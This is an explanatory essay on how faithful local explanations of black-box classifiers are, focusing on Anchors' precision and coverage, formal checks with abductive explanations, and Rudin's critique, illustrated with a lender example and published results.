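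The result is worse if high debt is rare. With a share of 4%, "new job" alone has a precision of 0.98 and "late payment" only 0.52, so the anchor for this applicant is "new job", which played no part in the refusal.

### What the 95% refers to

A threshold of 0.95 allows up to 5% of the sampled inputs that satisfy the anchor to get a different prediction, and these exceptions may be spread unevenly. When 96% of the sampled people have high debt, the exceptions to "late payment" are all people with neither high debt nor a new job, whom the lender always accepts. The anchor is wrong for half the people with a late payment and no high debt, but its overall precision of 0.98 does not show this. Only a formal check, which covers every possible input, could rule out such a group.

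The percentage also depends on how the explainer produces its samples. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues take rows from a validation data set, overwrite the features named in the rule, and leave the rest unchanged. This preserves correlations among the other features but breaks their correlations with the features in the rule. Suppose that half of a lender's real applicants have both a late payment and a new job, that the other half have neither, and that high debt is equally common in both groups. Every real applicant with a late payment would have been refused. But the sampler would also write late payments into the rows of people without a new job, which would lower the measured precision to 0.75.

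The artificial applicants are useful in that example because they show that late payment alone is not enough for the model. Artificial rows also matter for one of the paper's conclusions. One anchor for a model that predicts re-arrest is "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property", and Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair if used for bail. A surrogate might mention race only because it is correlated with something the model does use. With anchors, overwriting race while leaving the rest of the row alone can't change the output of a model that ignores race, so adding race as a condition would reduce coverage without improving precision. A perfect search would therefore leave race out, but tests on text have shown that an approximate search sometimes includes such unnecessary conditions.

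The probability of 1 − δ covers only errors due to sampling from *D*, not errors on new data from elsewhere. The guarantee on the choice of candidates applies to each step, not to the search as a whole. There is also no formal limit on the rule's length. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes that the rule expands until it meets the precision threshold, which it can always do by including every feature.

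In software, even a rule that includes every feature can miss the precision threshold. Anchors follows LIME in cutting numeric features into ranges, so such a rule fixes only the ranges, and the black box may treat two inputs in the same ranges differently. According to Seldon's *anchor text* documentation, Alibi in such cases returns the candidate with the highest coverage, even though it misses the threshold. A user who reads the rule but not its reported precision would mistake it for an anchor.

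Other researchers have measured widely varying precision for Anchors. *MiSS* (2026), which proposes a competing method for 3D shapes, reports that Anchors' rules had a precision of 98.1% on bank data and 85.9% on breast cancer data. On one collection of 3D shapes, their precision was 58.6% for one neural network and 83.3% for another.

### Precision and coverage on new cases

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors hold on data the explainer had not used. They trained three models on each of three tables: census income data, records of people released from prison, and loans from the website Lending Club. They explained the predictions for a validation set and then simulated users who applied each explanation to a separate test set. A user with an anchor predicts only when the anchor applies, while a "naive" LIME user predicts every case by adding up the weights, however different the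 case is from the one explained. Precision here is the share of the user's predictions that match the model's.

| Data | Model | Anchor precision | Naive LIME precision | Anchor coverage | Tuned LIME coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Income | boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Income | neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
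| Re-arrest | logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Re-arrest | boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Re-arrest | neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans | logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Loans | boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Loans | neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

Anchor precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and naive LIME precision from 65.7% to 81.0%. Seven of the nine anchor averages are above the 95% target and the other two are close to it, so the estimates from sampling carried over well to real cases. The gap between the methods overstates the advantage of anchors, because a naive LIME user answers every question while an anchor user can leave most of them unanswered.

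The last column gives a fairer comparison, with a LIME user who predicts only when the linear model is confident enough. The cut-off was tuned on the test set to match the anchors' precision. This user covers more cases than the anchor user in five of the nine rows and fewer in four. No real user could do this tuning, however, because the right cut-off ranged from 67% to 91% and often differed greatly between models on the same data. The main advantage of anchors over LIME in this test is that the user knows when to apply them.

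One anchor describes very little of the model. On average, an anchor applied to between 1.1% of new cases, for the neural network on the re-arrest data, and 28.6%. Users can see more of the model by reading several anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues adapted a procedure from LIME to pick the anchors that together cover the most validation cases. For the boosted trees on the re-arrest data, ten anchors chosen this way covered about half of the test cases. In their 2016 experiments, just two rules covered 65% of the income data and 81% of a hospital data set. They also ran a study with 26 real users.

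A stricter threshold would reduce coverage further. *ReasonX* (2026) found that raising the minimum confidence required of Anchors made its rules longer and less general.

### Boundaries, conflicts and strange samples

Coverage is lowest where people may most want an explanation, near the line between acceptance and refusal. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whose income a model predicts to be above $50,000 with a probability of only 0.57. Almost any change to his data reverses the prediction, so his anchor includes conditions on nine of his twelve features, among them age range, race, sex, marital status, schooling and occupation. A reader learns little from it except that the case is borderline. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such cases, although readers may still apply it too widely.

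Anchors from different cases can also contradict each other. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely because anchors must have high precision. If it happens, they suggest alerting the user and perhaps raising the threshold. The lender's policy shows how a conflict can arise at a threshold of 0.95. With 96% high debt, the refusal anchor for the applicant with all three traits is "late payment". An accepted applicant with a late payment but neither high debt nor a new job gets the acceptance anchor "NOT high debt AND NOT new job". This second applicant satisfies both anchors. The acceptance anchor is correct, with a precision of 1. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would remove the conflict, since late payment alone would no longer pass.

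Every method that perturbs its inputs also needs samples that make sense. For an image, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the patches named in the anchor and cover the rest with a different picture. The anchor for a photograph that a network labels "beagle" consists of parts of the dog, and the network still gives that label with high confidence when the rest of the image shows an underwater scene or a human body. They find these images bizarre but informative, because they show that legs, for example, are not essential for the network to give the label "beagle". They also warn against using such anchors to compare images.

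Strange samples can reveal a fault that would not show up in ordinary data. A system that answers questions about pictures replied "dog" when asked what animal a picture featured. The anchor was the word "What". When the question kept that word, the system also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" and to a meaningless question about a toenail in a flowchart. A developer could learn from this that the system's answer depends little on most of the question.

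### Anchors for text

For text, the published method and the released software use different samples. The paper describes replacing words with similar ones of the same grammatical type to keep the sentences coherent. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, found that the official code by default replaces words with a placeholder for an unknown word. Each word outside the anchor has an even chance of being replaced. The default code also looks for the shortest anchor rather than the one with the widest coverage, which takes a lot of computation. A user of the default software therefore gets a precision measured on sentences full of placeholders. The software can use a language model to fill in the replaced words instead, but in their test this took ten times as long and produced longer anchors.

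Lopardo and colleagues then applied Anchors to models simple enough that the right explanation was known. They proved that an exhaustive search, which computes the exact precision of every possible rule, never includes a word that the model ignores. The actual software can include such words. They built a classifier in which the word "indie" had a coefficient of zero and ran the default program 100 times on the same review. "Indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors. It did not appear often, but a reader who saw one of those anchors could not know that the word was irrelevant. Lopardo and colleagues attribute the error to the approximate search.

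Anchors can also omit relevant words, and exhaustive search omits them too. One of their classifiers rates a review as positive if it contains both "very" and "good". If a review contains each word once, the anchor correctly includes both. If "very" occurs five times, the sampler removes all five in only one of 32 samples on average. "Good" alone then has a precision of 31/32, or about 0.97, and "very" drops out of the anchor. With four occurrences, the precision is 15/16, or about 0.94, and "very" stays in. Experiments with the default software confirmed the switch, with some variation between runs. As in the lender's 96% case, when one of two interacting features is almost always present in the samples, the other appears sufficient.

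The results are more reassuring for linear classifiers. Anchors ranks the words that favour the prediction by their coefficient multiplied by a factor for rarity, and adds them, highest first, until it reaches the threshold. Its choices match this theory most closely when the classifier is uncertain. On IMDB film reviews, the overlap between the anchor and the words the theory predicts was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 for all positive reviews, and 0.59 for those where the classifier's confidence was below 0.75. When a classifier is very confident, many different sets of words pass the threshold, and Anchors picks among them more or less at random. Lopardo and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks.

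### Alternatives and a faster search

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents LORE, a method that obtains its rule from a small decision tree. A genetic algorithm starts with copies of the case, then mixes and mutates them over ten generations, giving higher scores to inputs that are close to the case but not identical to it. It runs once for inputs with the same decision as the case and once for inputs with the opposite decision. LORE then fits the tree to the combined set. The case's path through the tree becomes the rule. The paths to the other decision that require the fewest changes become counterfactual rules, which describe what would have to be different.

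In one of the paper's examples, a 22-year-old without a job or a car asks for a loan of 10,000. The rule for the refusal is "age at most 25, no job, amount over 5,000". Under one counterfactual rule, someone over 25 who asks for at most 5,000 gets the loan. Under another, a clerk with a car gets it. Anchors does not identify changes like these that would reverse the decision. For the lender's applicant, that would be the useful part of the explanation, because clearing the late payment would lead to acceptance, but clearing the debt or keeping the job longer would not.

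Guidotti and colleagues report that LORE had precision similar to that of Anchors and consistently wider coverage. LORE was also more stable when they explained the same cases ten times and measured how far the features in the rules overlapped. On German credit data with a support vector machine, the overlap was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors, but on COMPAS data with the same kind of model, the two were almost equal. LORE has no precision threshold, so it offers no guarantee like that of Anchors. Using a tree doesn't ensure that the rule matches the model's own either. If the tree for the lender grows one question at a time from the eight kinds of applicant, it will not begin with debt, because the refusal rate is one half with or without debt. Its path for the applicant could again be "late payment AND new job".

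The other practical objection to Anchors is that it is slow. *ReasonX*, which takes its rules from an existing surrogate tree, was 10 to 100 times faster. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) keeps the original search but avoids starting from the empty rule each time. If no stored case is similar enough to the new one, it runs the full search and stores an unfinished rule from it with a precision of at least 0.8. When a similar case arrives, it replaces the conditions in the stored rule with the closest matching features of the new case, then adds conditions until the rule's precision reaches 0.95.

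The gain is largest when queries are slow. When Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, rated the sentiment of film reviews, the average time per explanation fell from 513 to 59 seconds, and the number of samples fell by 87%. For Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, the search ran 4.6 and 2.9 times as fast on two text data sets. For the random forests, boosted trees, small neural network and image classifier that Yu and colleagues also tested, it ran 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast. The rules for Llama grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions on average, and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues ran both methods with δ = 0.6, so by their own definition the rules had to meet the precision target with a probability of only 0.4, compared with 0.95 in the original paper. The precision they measured was nearly the same for both methods.

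## Testing an explanation against the model it describes

The explainer estimates an anchor's reported precision from samples it generated itself. Independent checks include trying the anchor on fresh cases, running the explainer on a model whose rules are already known, and proving that the anchor holds for every possible input. A proof is the strictest of these tests, but it requires the model's complete formula, whereas trying fresh cases requires only the model's outputs. Independent checks also matter because a model's owner can deliberately mislead an explainer.

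### Agreement on fresh cases

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two measures. Sufficiency is the share of cases to which an explanation applies that get the same prediction as the explained case. Consistency is the same share among cases that receive the identical explanation. Despite the word "faithfulness" in the title, both are forms of fidelity, because they compare predictions and not the features behind them. For an anchor, sufficiency is precision measured on cases that arise in practice instead of the explainer's artificial ones.

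In one example, a model predicted that a 38-year-old man who worked in farming or fishing earned at most $50,000. With the threshold at 0.95, Anchors returned a rule with three conditions. The rule applied to 1,690 test records, and the model gave 1,655 of them, or 98%, the same prediction. One of the conditions was an upper limit on "fnlwgt", a weight that census statisticians attach to each record. The high agreement doesn't show whether the model used that weight for this man.

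The test also needs many cases. Dasgupta and colleagues compare each case with the others to which its explanation applies, and if there are none, the explanation scores zero. On film reviews, in samples of 1,000, an explainer that highlighted every word scored zero, although its true sufficiency is 1. Anchors scored 0.61, compared with 0.48 for always highlighting the first word and 0.71 for highlighting the word with the largest coefficient in the model. Because of the zeros, 0.61 is not an estimate of the anchors' precision. In another test, a decision tree with 2,048 leaves was used as its own explanation, which guaranteed perfect agreement, yet the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 cases.

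Results for one population may not carry over to another. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided census records into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors was the most consistent of four explainers in one group (0.934), and SHAP was the most consistent in the other (0.885). They advise testing an explainer on the population where it will be used.

LIME doesn't specify where its weights apply, so its sufficiency is undefined, but we can still measure how far its linear model is from the black box near the case. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* makes the most recent such comparison, between LIME and short linear models that a solver optimizes directly. On the census data, LIME's error was 0.144 and the solver's was 0.152. On COMPAS, the errors were 0.094 and 0.104. LIME's error was also slightly lower on a third data set, and the two methods' errors were almost equal on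 two others. LIME's search for weights is therefore not the main source of its errors, and a better search for short linear models would gain little.

The solver's explanation had to reproduce the black box's output for the explained case. LIME doesn't have to meet this condition, and its explanation can get that output wrong. For the policy with the single rule "late payment AND high debt", the linear fit gives 0.75 to an applicant with both traits, although the lender always refuses such applicants.

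*Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) tests Anchors on random inputs instead of real cases and compares it with a new explainer that also only queries the black box. The new explainer draws labelled samples and uses a constraint solver to build a rule from at most *k* features of the case. The rule predicts the case's label wherever it applies and the opposite label everywhere else, and the solver looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the samples. For rules of up to five conditions chosen from 60 features, the paper's formula requires about 4,800 samples to come within 0.1 of the best possible error with 95% probability. This guarantee covers the average over many cases, so a single explanation can be much worse.

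The solver and Anchors were both used to explain neural networks trained on 25 data sets. When explanations were limited to five conditions, the solver's average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.66 and Anchors' from 0.28 to 0.97, with the solver's lower on every data set. On most data sets, the solver used its full limit of 60 seconds per explanation, while Anchors took less than one second.

These figures are little evidence of how anchors perform on real people. Koriche and colleagues cut each attribute into three ranges and then tested on random combinations of yes-or-no features. If the 12 features in the smallest data set stand for four attributes with three ranges each, only 81 of the 4,096 combinations could describe a person, because the rest don't put every attribute in exactly one range. Koriche and colleagues also report that the rules from Anchors sometimes predicted a different label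 than the network gave the case. The definition of an anchor rules this out, so part of the gap may come from how they ran the method.

### Models whose rules are known

When the explained model is a decision tree, one can see which features lie on a case's path and calculate a rule's precision exactly by counting the inputs that satisfy the rule and reach each leaf. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with three features. A rule that fixes only the third leaves 16 possible inputs, and 15 of them reach leaves with the same prediction as the case, so the rule's precision is 15/16, or about 0.94.

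They ran Anchors with a threshold of 0.95 on up to 500 cases from each of seven data sets, sampling once from the original training data and once from uniformly drawn data. For comparison, they computed the shortest explanation with a proven precision of at least 95%. In the table, "off path" is the average share of an anchor's features that are not on the case's path. All precisions are averages, calculated as if every possible input were equally likely.

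| Data | Path length | Proven: length | Proven: precision | Anchors, training data: length | Precision | Off path | Anchors, uniform data: length | Precision | Off path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 10.7 | 6.2 | 98.4% | 7.0 | 76.8% | 26.8% | 10.0 | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| dermatology | 5.1 | 4.1 | 99.7% | 4.8 | 32.9% | 58.1% | 13.1 | 87.2% | 43.2% |
| kr-vs-kp (chess) | 6.6 | 3.9 | 98.1% | 7.9 | 69.4% | 44.8% | 3.6 | 97.3% | 16.6% |
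| letter | 11.8 | 8.0 | 99.6% | 13.2 | 71.3% | 43.1% | 13.7 | 66.3% | 47.3% |
| soybean | 7.3 | 6.4 | 99.8% | 8.6 | 33.6% | 55.4% | 19.2 | 75.0% | 66.0% |
| spambase | 8.5 | 3.7 | 96.1% | 6.3 | 63.3% | 65.3% | 28.0 | 65.3% | 86.2% |
| texture | 6.6 | 5.4 | 99.3% | 16.5 | 32.2% | 80.6% | 17.5 | 31.6% | 84.4% |

The uniform data are a fairer test of Anchors than the training data. Anchors is meant to be precise only on its perturbation distribution, and for the training data, where precisions were low, Izza and colleagues sampled from one distribution and measured on another. For the uniform data they sampled and measured on the same kind of input, and only the chess anchors reached 95%. On spambase, a set of emails, the anchors averaged 28 conditions and a precision of 65.3%, while fewer than four well-chosen conditions were enough for 96.1%. Izza and colleagues add that the software can generate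 samples from outside the distribution it receives, which may account for some of the shortfall.

A feature that is off the path doesn't make an anchor false. In the lender's tree, the path of the applicant with all three traits doesn't include the job, so one of the two conditions in "Late payment AND new job" is off the path, but the anchor still has a precision of 1. Most of the anchors in the table can't be defended this way, because their precision is also low.

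In *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a rule model for Lending Club loans and then ran Anchors on it as if it were a black box. For one borrower whom the model expected to default, the anchor included a condition that appeared in none of the rules that had fired, namely that the loan amount was at least 9.5 on the model's scale. Chen and colleagues conclude that the anchor is wrong and could lead the borrower to ask for a smaller loan needlessly.

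The anchor fails as an account of the rules that fired, which is how Chen and colleagues used it. But this is a single case, and it doesn't show that the anchor was false, since an anchor need not list the rules that fired. The loan amount may have mattered. One of the printed rules counts in a borrower's favour if the loan amount is below 9.2, the last payment is large enough and the application is an individual one. A loan of 9.5 or more prevents that rule from firing. Whether a smaller loan would have helped this borrower depends on the rule's other two conditions.

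### Proof over every possible input

The strictest test compares an explanation with a definition that allows no exceptions. An abductive explanation is a set of the case's feature values that guarantees the prediction and contains nothing superfluous. In symbols, a set *S* of features guarantees the prediction *f(x)* if

for every possible input z: if z agrees with x on all features in S, then f(z) = f(x)

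A set of features *S* is an abductive explanation if fixing those features at their values in the input guarantees the model's prediction, and removing any feature from *S* breaks that guarantee. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, call this a PI-explanation and describe an anchor as its probabilistic extension. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) introduced the approach based on abductive reasoning in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*.

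The program starts with all the features of the case and tries to remove them one at a time. For each feature, a solver searches for an input that matches the case on the other remaining features but gets a different prediction. The program removes the feature if no such input exists and keeps it otherwise. One pass is enough, because removing other features cannot make a necessary feature unnecessary.

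For the lender's applicant with all three traits, the result depends on the order in which the program tries to remove them. If it tries the new job first, it ends with the lender's own rule, "late payment AND high debt". If it tries high debt first, it ends with "late payment AND new job". Both are abductive explanations, so proving that an explanation is always true does not establish that it is faithful to the computation.

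To compare explainers by this standard, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, use three labels:

- An explanation is optimistic if at least one input that it covers gets a different prediction. "Late payment" by itself is optimistic, because the lender accepts someone with a late payment but neither high debt nor a new job.
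- It is pessimistic if it has no exceptions but at least one condition can be dropped, like a list of all three traits.
- It is realistic if it has no exceptions and every condition is needed, which makes it an abductive explanation.

### The pit viper and the toad

Ignatiev and colleagues applied these labels to boosted trees, a black box that adds up scores from many small decision trees. Each path through a tree becomes a logical constraint under which the tree contributes the score at the end of the path if the path's conditions hold. Further constraints add up the scores for each class and make the class with the highest total the prediction. To check an anchor, a solver looks for an input that satisfies all these constraints and the anchor's conditions but gets a different prediction. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the anchor holds everywhere.

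Their illustration is a toy model that sorts animals into seven classes. Each class has one tree, and each tree has one question.

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| amphibian | tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| bird | feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| bug | six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
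| fish | fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| invertebrate | backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
| mammal | milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
| reptile | venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this with the conditions "no hair, no milk, not toothed, no fins". A toad meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The toad is in the same data set as the viper, so it isn't an artificial input. The table also shows that if an animal meets the four conditions and has feathers, the model classifies it as a bird. The model doesn't use hair or teeth, so half of the anchor's conditions are irrelevant to its classification.

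The corrected explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. It is longer than the anchor but has no exceptions. According to the scores in the table, "venomous" could replace "tail", so this prediction also has more than one abductive explanation.

### Results for LIME and Anchors

The main experiment used five data sets, three of them from the Anchors paper. "Recidivism" is that paper's re-arrest data, and "german" contains German credit records. For each data set, Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees with 50 trees per class and explained the prediction for every distinct record.

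| Data | Records | Anchors: optimistic | Anchors: pessimistic | Anchors: realistic | LIME: optimistic | LIME: pessimistic | LIME: realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% |
| lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| compas | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% |
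| german | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% |

On four of the five data sets, more than 80% of the anchors had at least one exception. On the lending data, 97% were realistic. The explanations for that data were short, averaging 1.3 conditions for Anchors and 1.4 after correction, so a single condition was often enough to determine the model's decision.

LIME had fewer optimistic explanations than Anchors on the other four data sets, but the comparison favours LIME. LIME needs a target length, and Ignatiev and colleagues gave it the length of an abductive explanation they had already computed. Anchors had to determine the length itself, and its rules were usually shorter. But the test also puts LIME at a disadvantage by treating its list of weighted features as a rule, although LIME was never claimed to produce rules.

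When an anchor was optimistic, the program repaired it by starting again from all the features of the case and trying to remove those outside the anchor first, which preserves many of the anchor's conditions. The corrected rules show how much the anchors had left out. On the german data, anchors had 2.2 conditions on average, corrected rules had 9.0, and even the shortest rules without exceptions had 6.3. On recidivism, the averages were 3.3, 6.0 and 5.5, respectively.

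Checking an anchor took less than 0.2 seconds on average on four data sets and 1.33 seconds on german. Repairs took under half a second on those four and 8 seconds on german, where finding the shortest possible explanation took about a minute. Someone who has full access to a model of this kind can therefore run a proof in a reasonable time. An applicant who sees only the decision cannot run one, and neither can an auditor who can only query the model. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) lists boosted trees and random forests among the models for which practical methods exist, but says that scaling to neural networks is still a problem.

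Abductive explanations can also be used to test scores, and this test is fairer to methods like LIME than reading their output as a rule. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, and a relevant feature should have a nonzero score. High debt is relevant to the refusal of the lender's applicant, but its LIME weight and its Shapley value are both zero. An irrelevant feature can also have a nonzero score. Marques-Silva describes a model with four yes-or-no features whose output is 1 when the fourth is present along with exactly two of the first three. If all four are present, the output is 0. The first three guarantee this output, so the fourth is irrelevant. Yet the fourth has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, 0.17 against 0.12 for each of the others.

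### Counting the exceptions

A single exception makes an anchor optimistic, so the labels don't distinguish an anchor that fails for one input in a million from one that fails for half of them. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues used model counting, which counts the inputs that satisfy a logical formula, to measure how often anchors fail. They counted the inputs an anchor covers and how many of those get the same prediction as the case being explained. The second count divided by the first is the anchor's precision, and it doesn't rely on the explainer's samples.

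They used binarized neural networks, in which every weight and activation is +1 or −1, because such a network translates into a logical formula. Exact counting was not feasible even for small networks, so they used an approximate counter whose error in practice is a few per cent.

The test used 300 anchors for each of three data sets, with a threshold of 0.95. The reported precision averaged about 0.99. Precision calculated from counts differed from the reported values by an average of 0.34 for adult, 0.25 for recidivism and 0.13 for lending. If nearly all the differences were overestimates, actual precision was roughly 0.65, 0.74 and 0.86.

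Anchors are local explanations, so Narodytska and colleagues repeated the count near the explained case, using only inputs that differed from it on at most half of the features outside the anchor. The average gap fell to 0.20 for adult, 0.21 for recidivism and 0.08 for lending, so distance from the case accounts for much of the gap on adult but little of it on recidivism.

### Inputs that cannot occur

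Defenders of Anchors can object that these tests apply a stricter standard than the method is designed to meet. Ribeiro and colleagues defined precision under a chosen distribution in 2016, and Yu and colleagues still do so in *MAnchors*. A threshold of 0.95 permits exceptions. A proof over all inputs also covers combinations that never occur, such as a husband who has never married, and an anchor that fails only for such people does not mislead anyone. Marques-Silva replies that the Anchors paper describes an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". That wording suggests a guarantee without exceptions, but the formal definition in the same paper includes the threshold.

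The defence largely succeeds for the percentages of optimistic anchors. Anchors for boosted trees on the recidivism data had an average precision of 94.8% in the Anchors paper's own test on new cases, while Ignatiev and colleagues found exceptions to 99.4% of anchors for the same kind of model. Both results can be true, because a rule that is right 95% of the time has exceptions. A reader who uses an anchor to guess the model's decision about similar people will usually be right, but can't rely on it to certify that no covered applicant will be treated differently.

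The defence is weaker against the counting results. A precision of 0.65 is far below 0.95, so the permitted exceptions cannot explain it. Impossible inputs might explain it, because Narodytska and colleagues treated every combination of values as valid, even near the case being explained. Marques-Silva cites their counts to answer the objection about impossible inputs, but the objection applies to those counts too.

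A test on images of handwritten digits avoids much of this difficulty. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) tested anchors for a classifier that had to tell threes from fives. It used a statistical model of the images to draw realistic completions of each anchor, so images that look nothing like digits should have little influence. The paper reports that the anchors had much lower precision on these images than the 0.95 requested. The promised precision covers only the explainer's own samples, so the reported figure doesn't tell a user how the anchor will perform on realistic images.

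Another way to deal with impossible inputs is to exclude them from the proof. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extract rules about the features that hold without exception in the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". An explanation then has to hold only for inputs that obey these rules. In their example from the census data, an abductive explanation for a high-income prediction lists education, marital status, occupation and relationship. Since every husband is married, the explanation no longer needs marital status.

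With such rules, the share of correct explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchors can rise significantly, which confirms that impossible inputs account for some of the failures in the earlier tests. But the method depends on the training data, and a combination that is merely absent from the data may turn up later. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues therefore also report which rules each explanation relies on, so that a person can examine them.

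Excluding impossible inputs can also make an explanation omit a feature that the model uses. Suppose all of the lender's applicants with a late payment also have high debt. With this constraint as background knowledge, "late payment" alone is an abductive explanation for the refusal. It has no exceptions among possible applicants and cannot be shortened, but it leaves out the debt that the lender's rule checks.

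## Whether an explanation of a black box can be faithful

Better explainers could avoid many of the errors that these tests revealed. Rudin argues that no explainer could avoid them all. The argument makes three claims:

1. An explanation that was completely faithful to a model would equal the model, and nobody would then need the model. Any explanation of a black box that people still need must therefore be wrong somewhere.
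2. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Since nobody knows when, nobody can trust the explanation or the black box.
3. Even an explanation that agrees with the model almost always may use different features.

### Partial statements and false ones

Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model intended to replicate most of a black box's behaviour, and the claim about complete faithfulness is correct for explanations of this kind. If a readable surrogate gave the same output as the black box for every input, the company could let the surrogate make the decisions. So if no readable model can do what the black box does, every readable surrogate gives a different output for some inputs.

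But an explanation doesn't have to cover every input. "The lender refuses everyone with a late payment and high debt" is an anchor with a precision of 1, but it covers only two of the eight kinds of applicant, so it could not replace the lender's policy. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a decision tree can be too large to grasp as a whole while each prediction still has a readable explanation, which is the path from the top of the tree to the outcome. In a balanced tree with a million outcomes, each path contains only about 20 questions. Although the path is a tiny part of the tree, it is faithful to the computation because it consists of the questions that led to the outcome.

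Rudin's reasoning also applies to a collection of exact rules that covers every input, because the collection would reproduce the black box. For a complex model, that collection may be too long to read. Thrun's 10,000 rules for a robot arm still left out about a sixth of the possible positions. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than "must be wrong": if a model has no short description, a short explanation either leaves something out or gets something wrong. An explainer restricted to exact rules will leave things out, and its rules may be long. On the German credit data, repairing the anchors increased their average length from about two conditions to nine.

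### When a tenth of the predictions are wrong

The company can compare the explanation's output with the black box's on the case being explained, because it has both. The surrogate "refuse if late payment" differs from the lender's black box on two of the eight kinds of applicant, and a lender who ran both would notice as soon as someone of either kind applied. An anchor always matches the black box's decision on the case it explains. The errors that nobody can see are on other inputs, including the same applicant's data after a change.

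Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who has a late payment, a new job and modest debt, and the surrogate also predicts a refusal. The applicant clears the late payment and expects to be accepted, but the lender refuses again under its new-job rule. The surrogate's correct prediction for the first application did not show that this would happen.

Rudin's argument is weaker when it moves from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) notes that information about a system's reliability can help clinicians justify accepting or overriding its output. A hospital can measure a model's error rate without an explainer. But the error rate does not show whether the model uses a feature it shouldn't, and an unreliable explanation makes that harder to find out.

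### The race explanation of COMPAS

Rudin's example of an explanation with the wrong features is one that cites race when the model uses only age and criminal history. Rudin believes that the news organization ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race contributed even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

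A linear model fitted to a program's scores can give weight to race even if the program doesn't use race. Suppose scores fall steeply with age during the early twenties and then level off. A straight line through them will be too low for the youngest defendants. If one racial group has more very young defendants than another, adding points for that group improves the fit.

COMPAS is secret, so ProPublica could not change only a defendant's race and rerun the score. An explainer that can query the model can avoid treating unused features as important, as LIME does by giving them a weight of about zero. The COMPAS example is therefore evidence against surrogates fitted to existing records, and weaker evidence against explainers in general. Rudin's broader claim still holds for LIME, which in one refusal gives the new job as much weight as the late payment, even though the new-job rule played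 no part.

Rudin proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. As a trend, a link between race and high scores could be true and important. It would describe who gets high scores without implying anything about what information the program uses.

### False, incomplete, or by a different route

Rudin's argument runs together several ways in which an explanation can fail. The lender's refusal of the applicant with all three traits illustrates them.

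| Explanation of the refusal | Is it true? | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| "The lender refuses everyone with a late payment." | No | False: the lender accepts people who have only a late payment |
| "The decision depended on late payment and debt." | Yes | Incomplete: it does not show how the two combine |
| "The lender refuses everyone with a late payment and a new job." | Yes | Different route: the new-job rule did not apply to this applicant |

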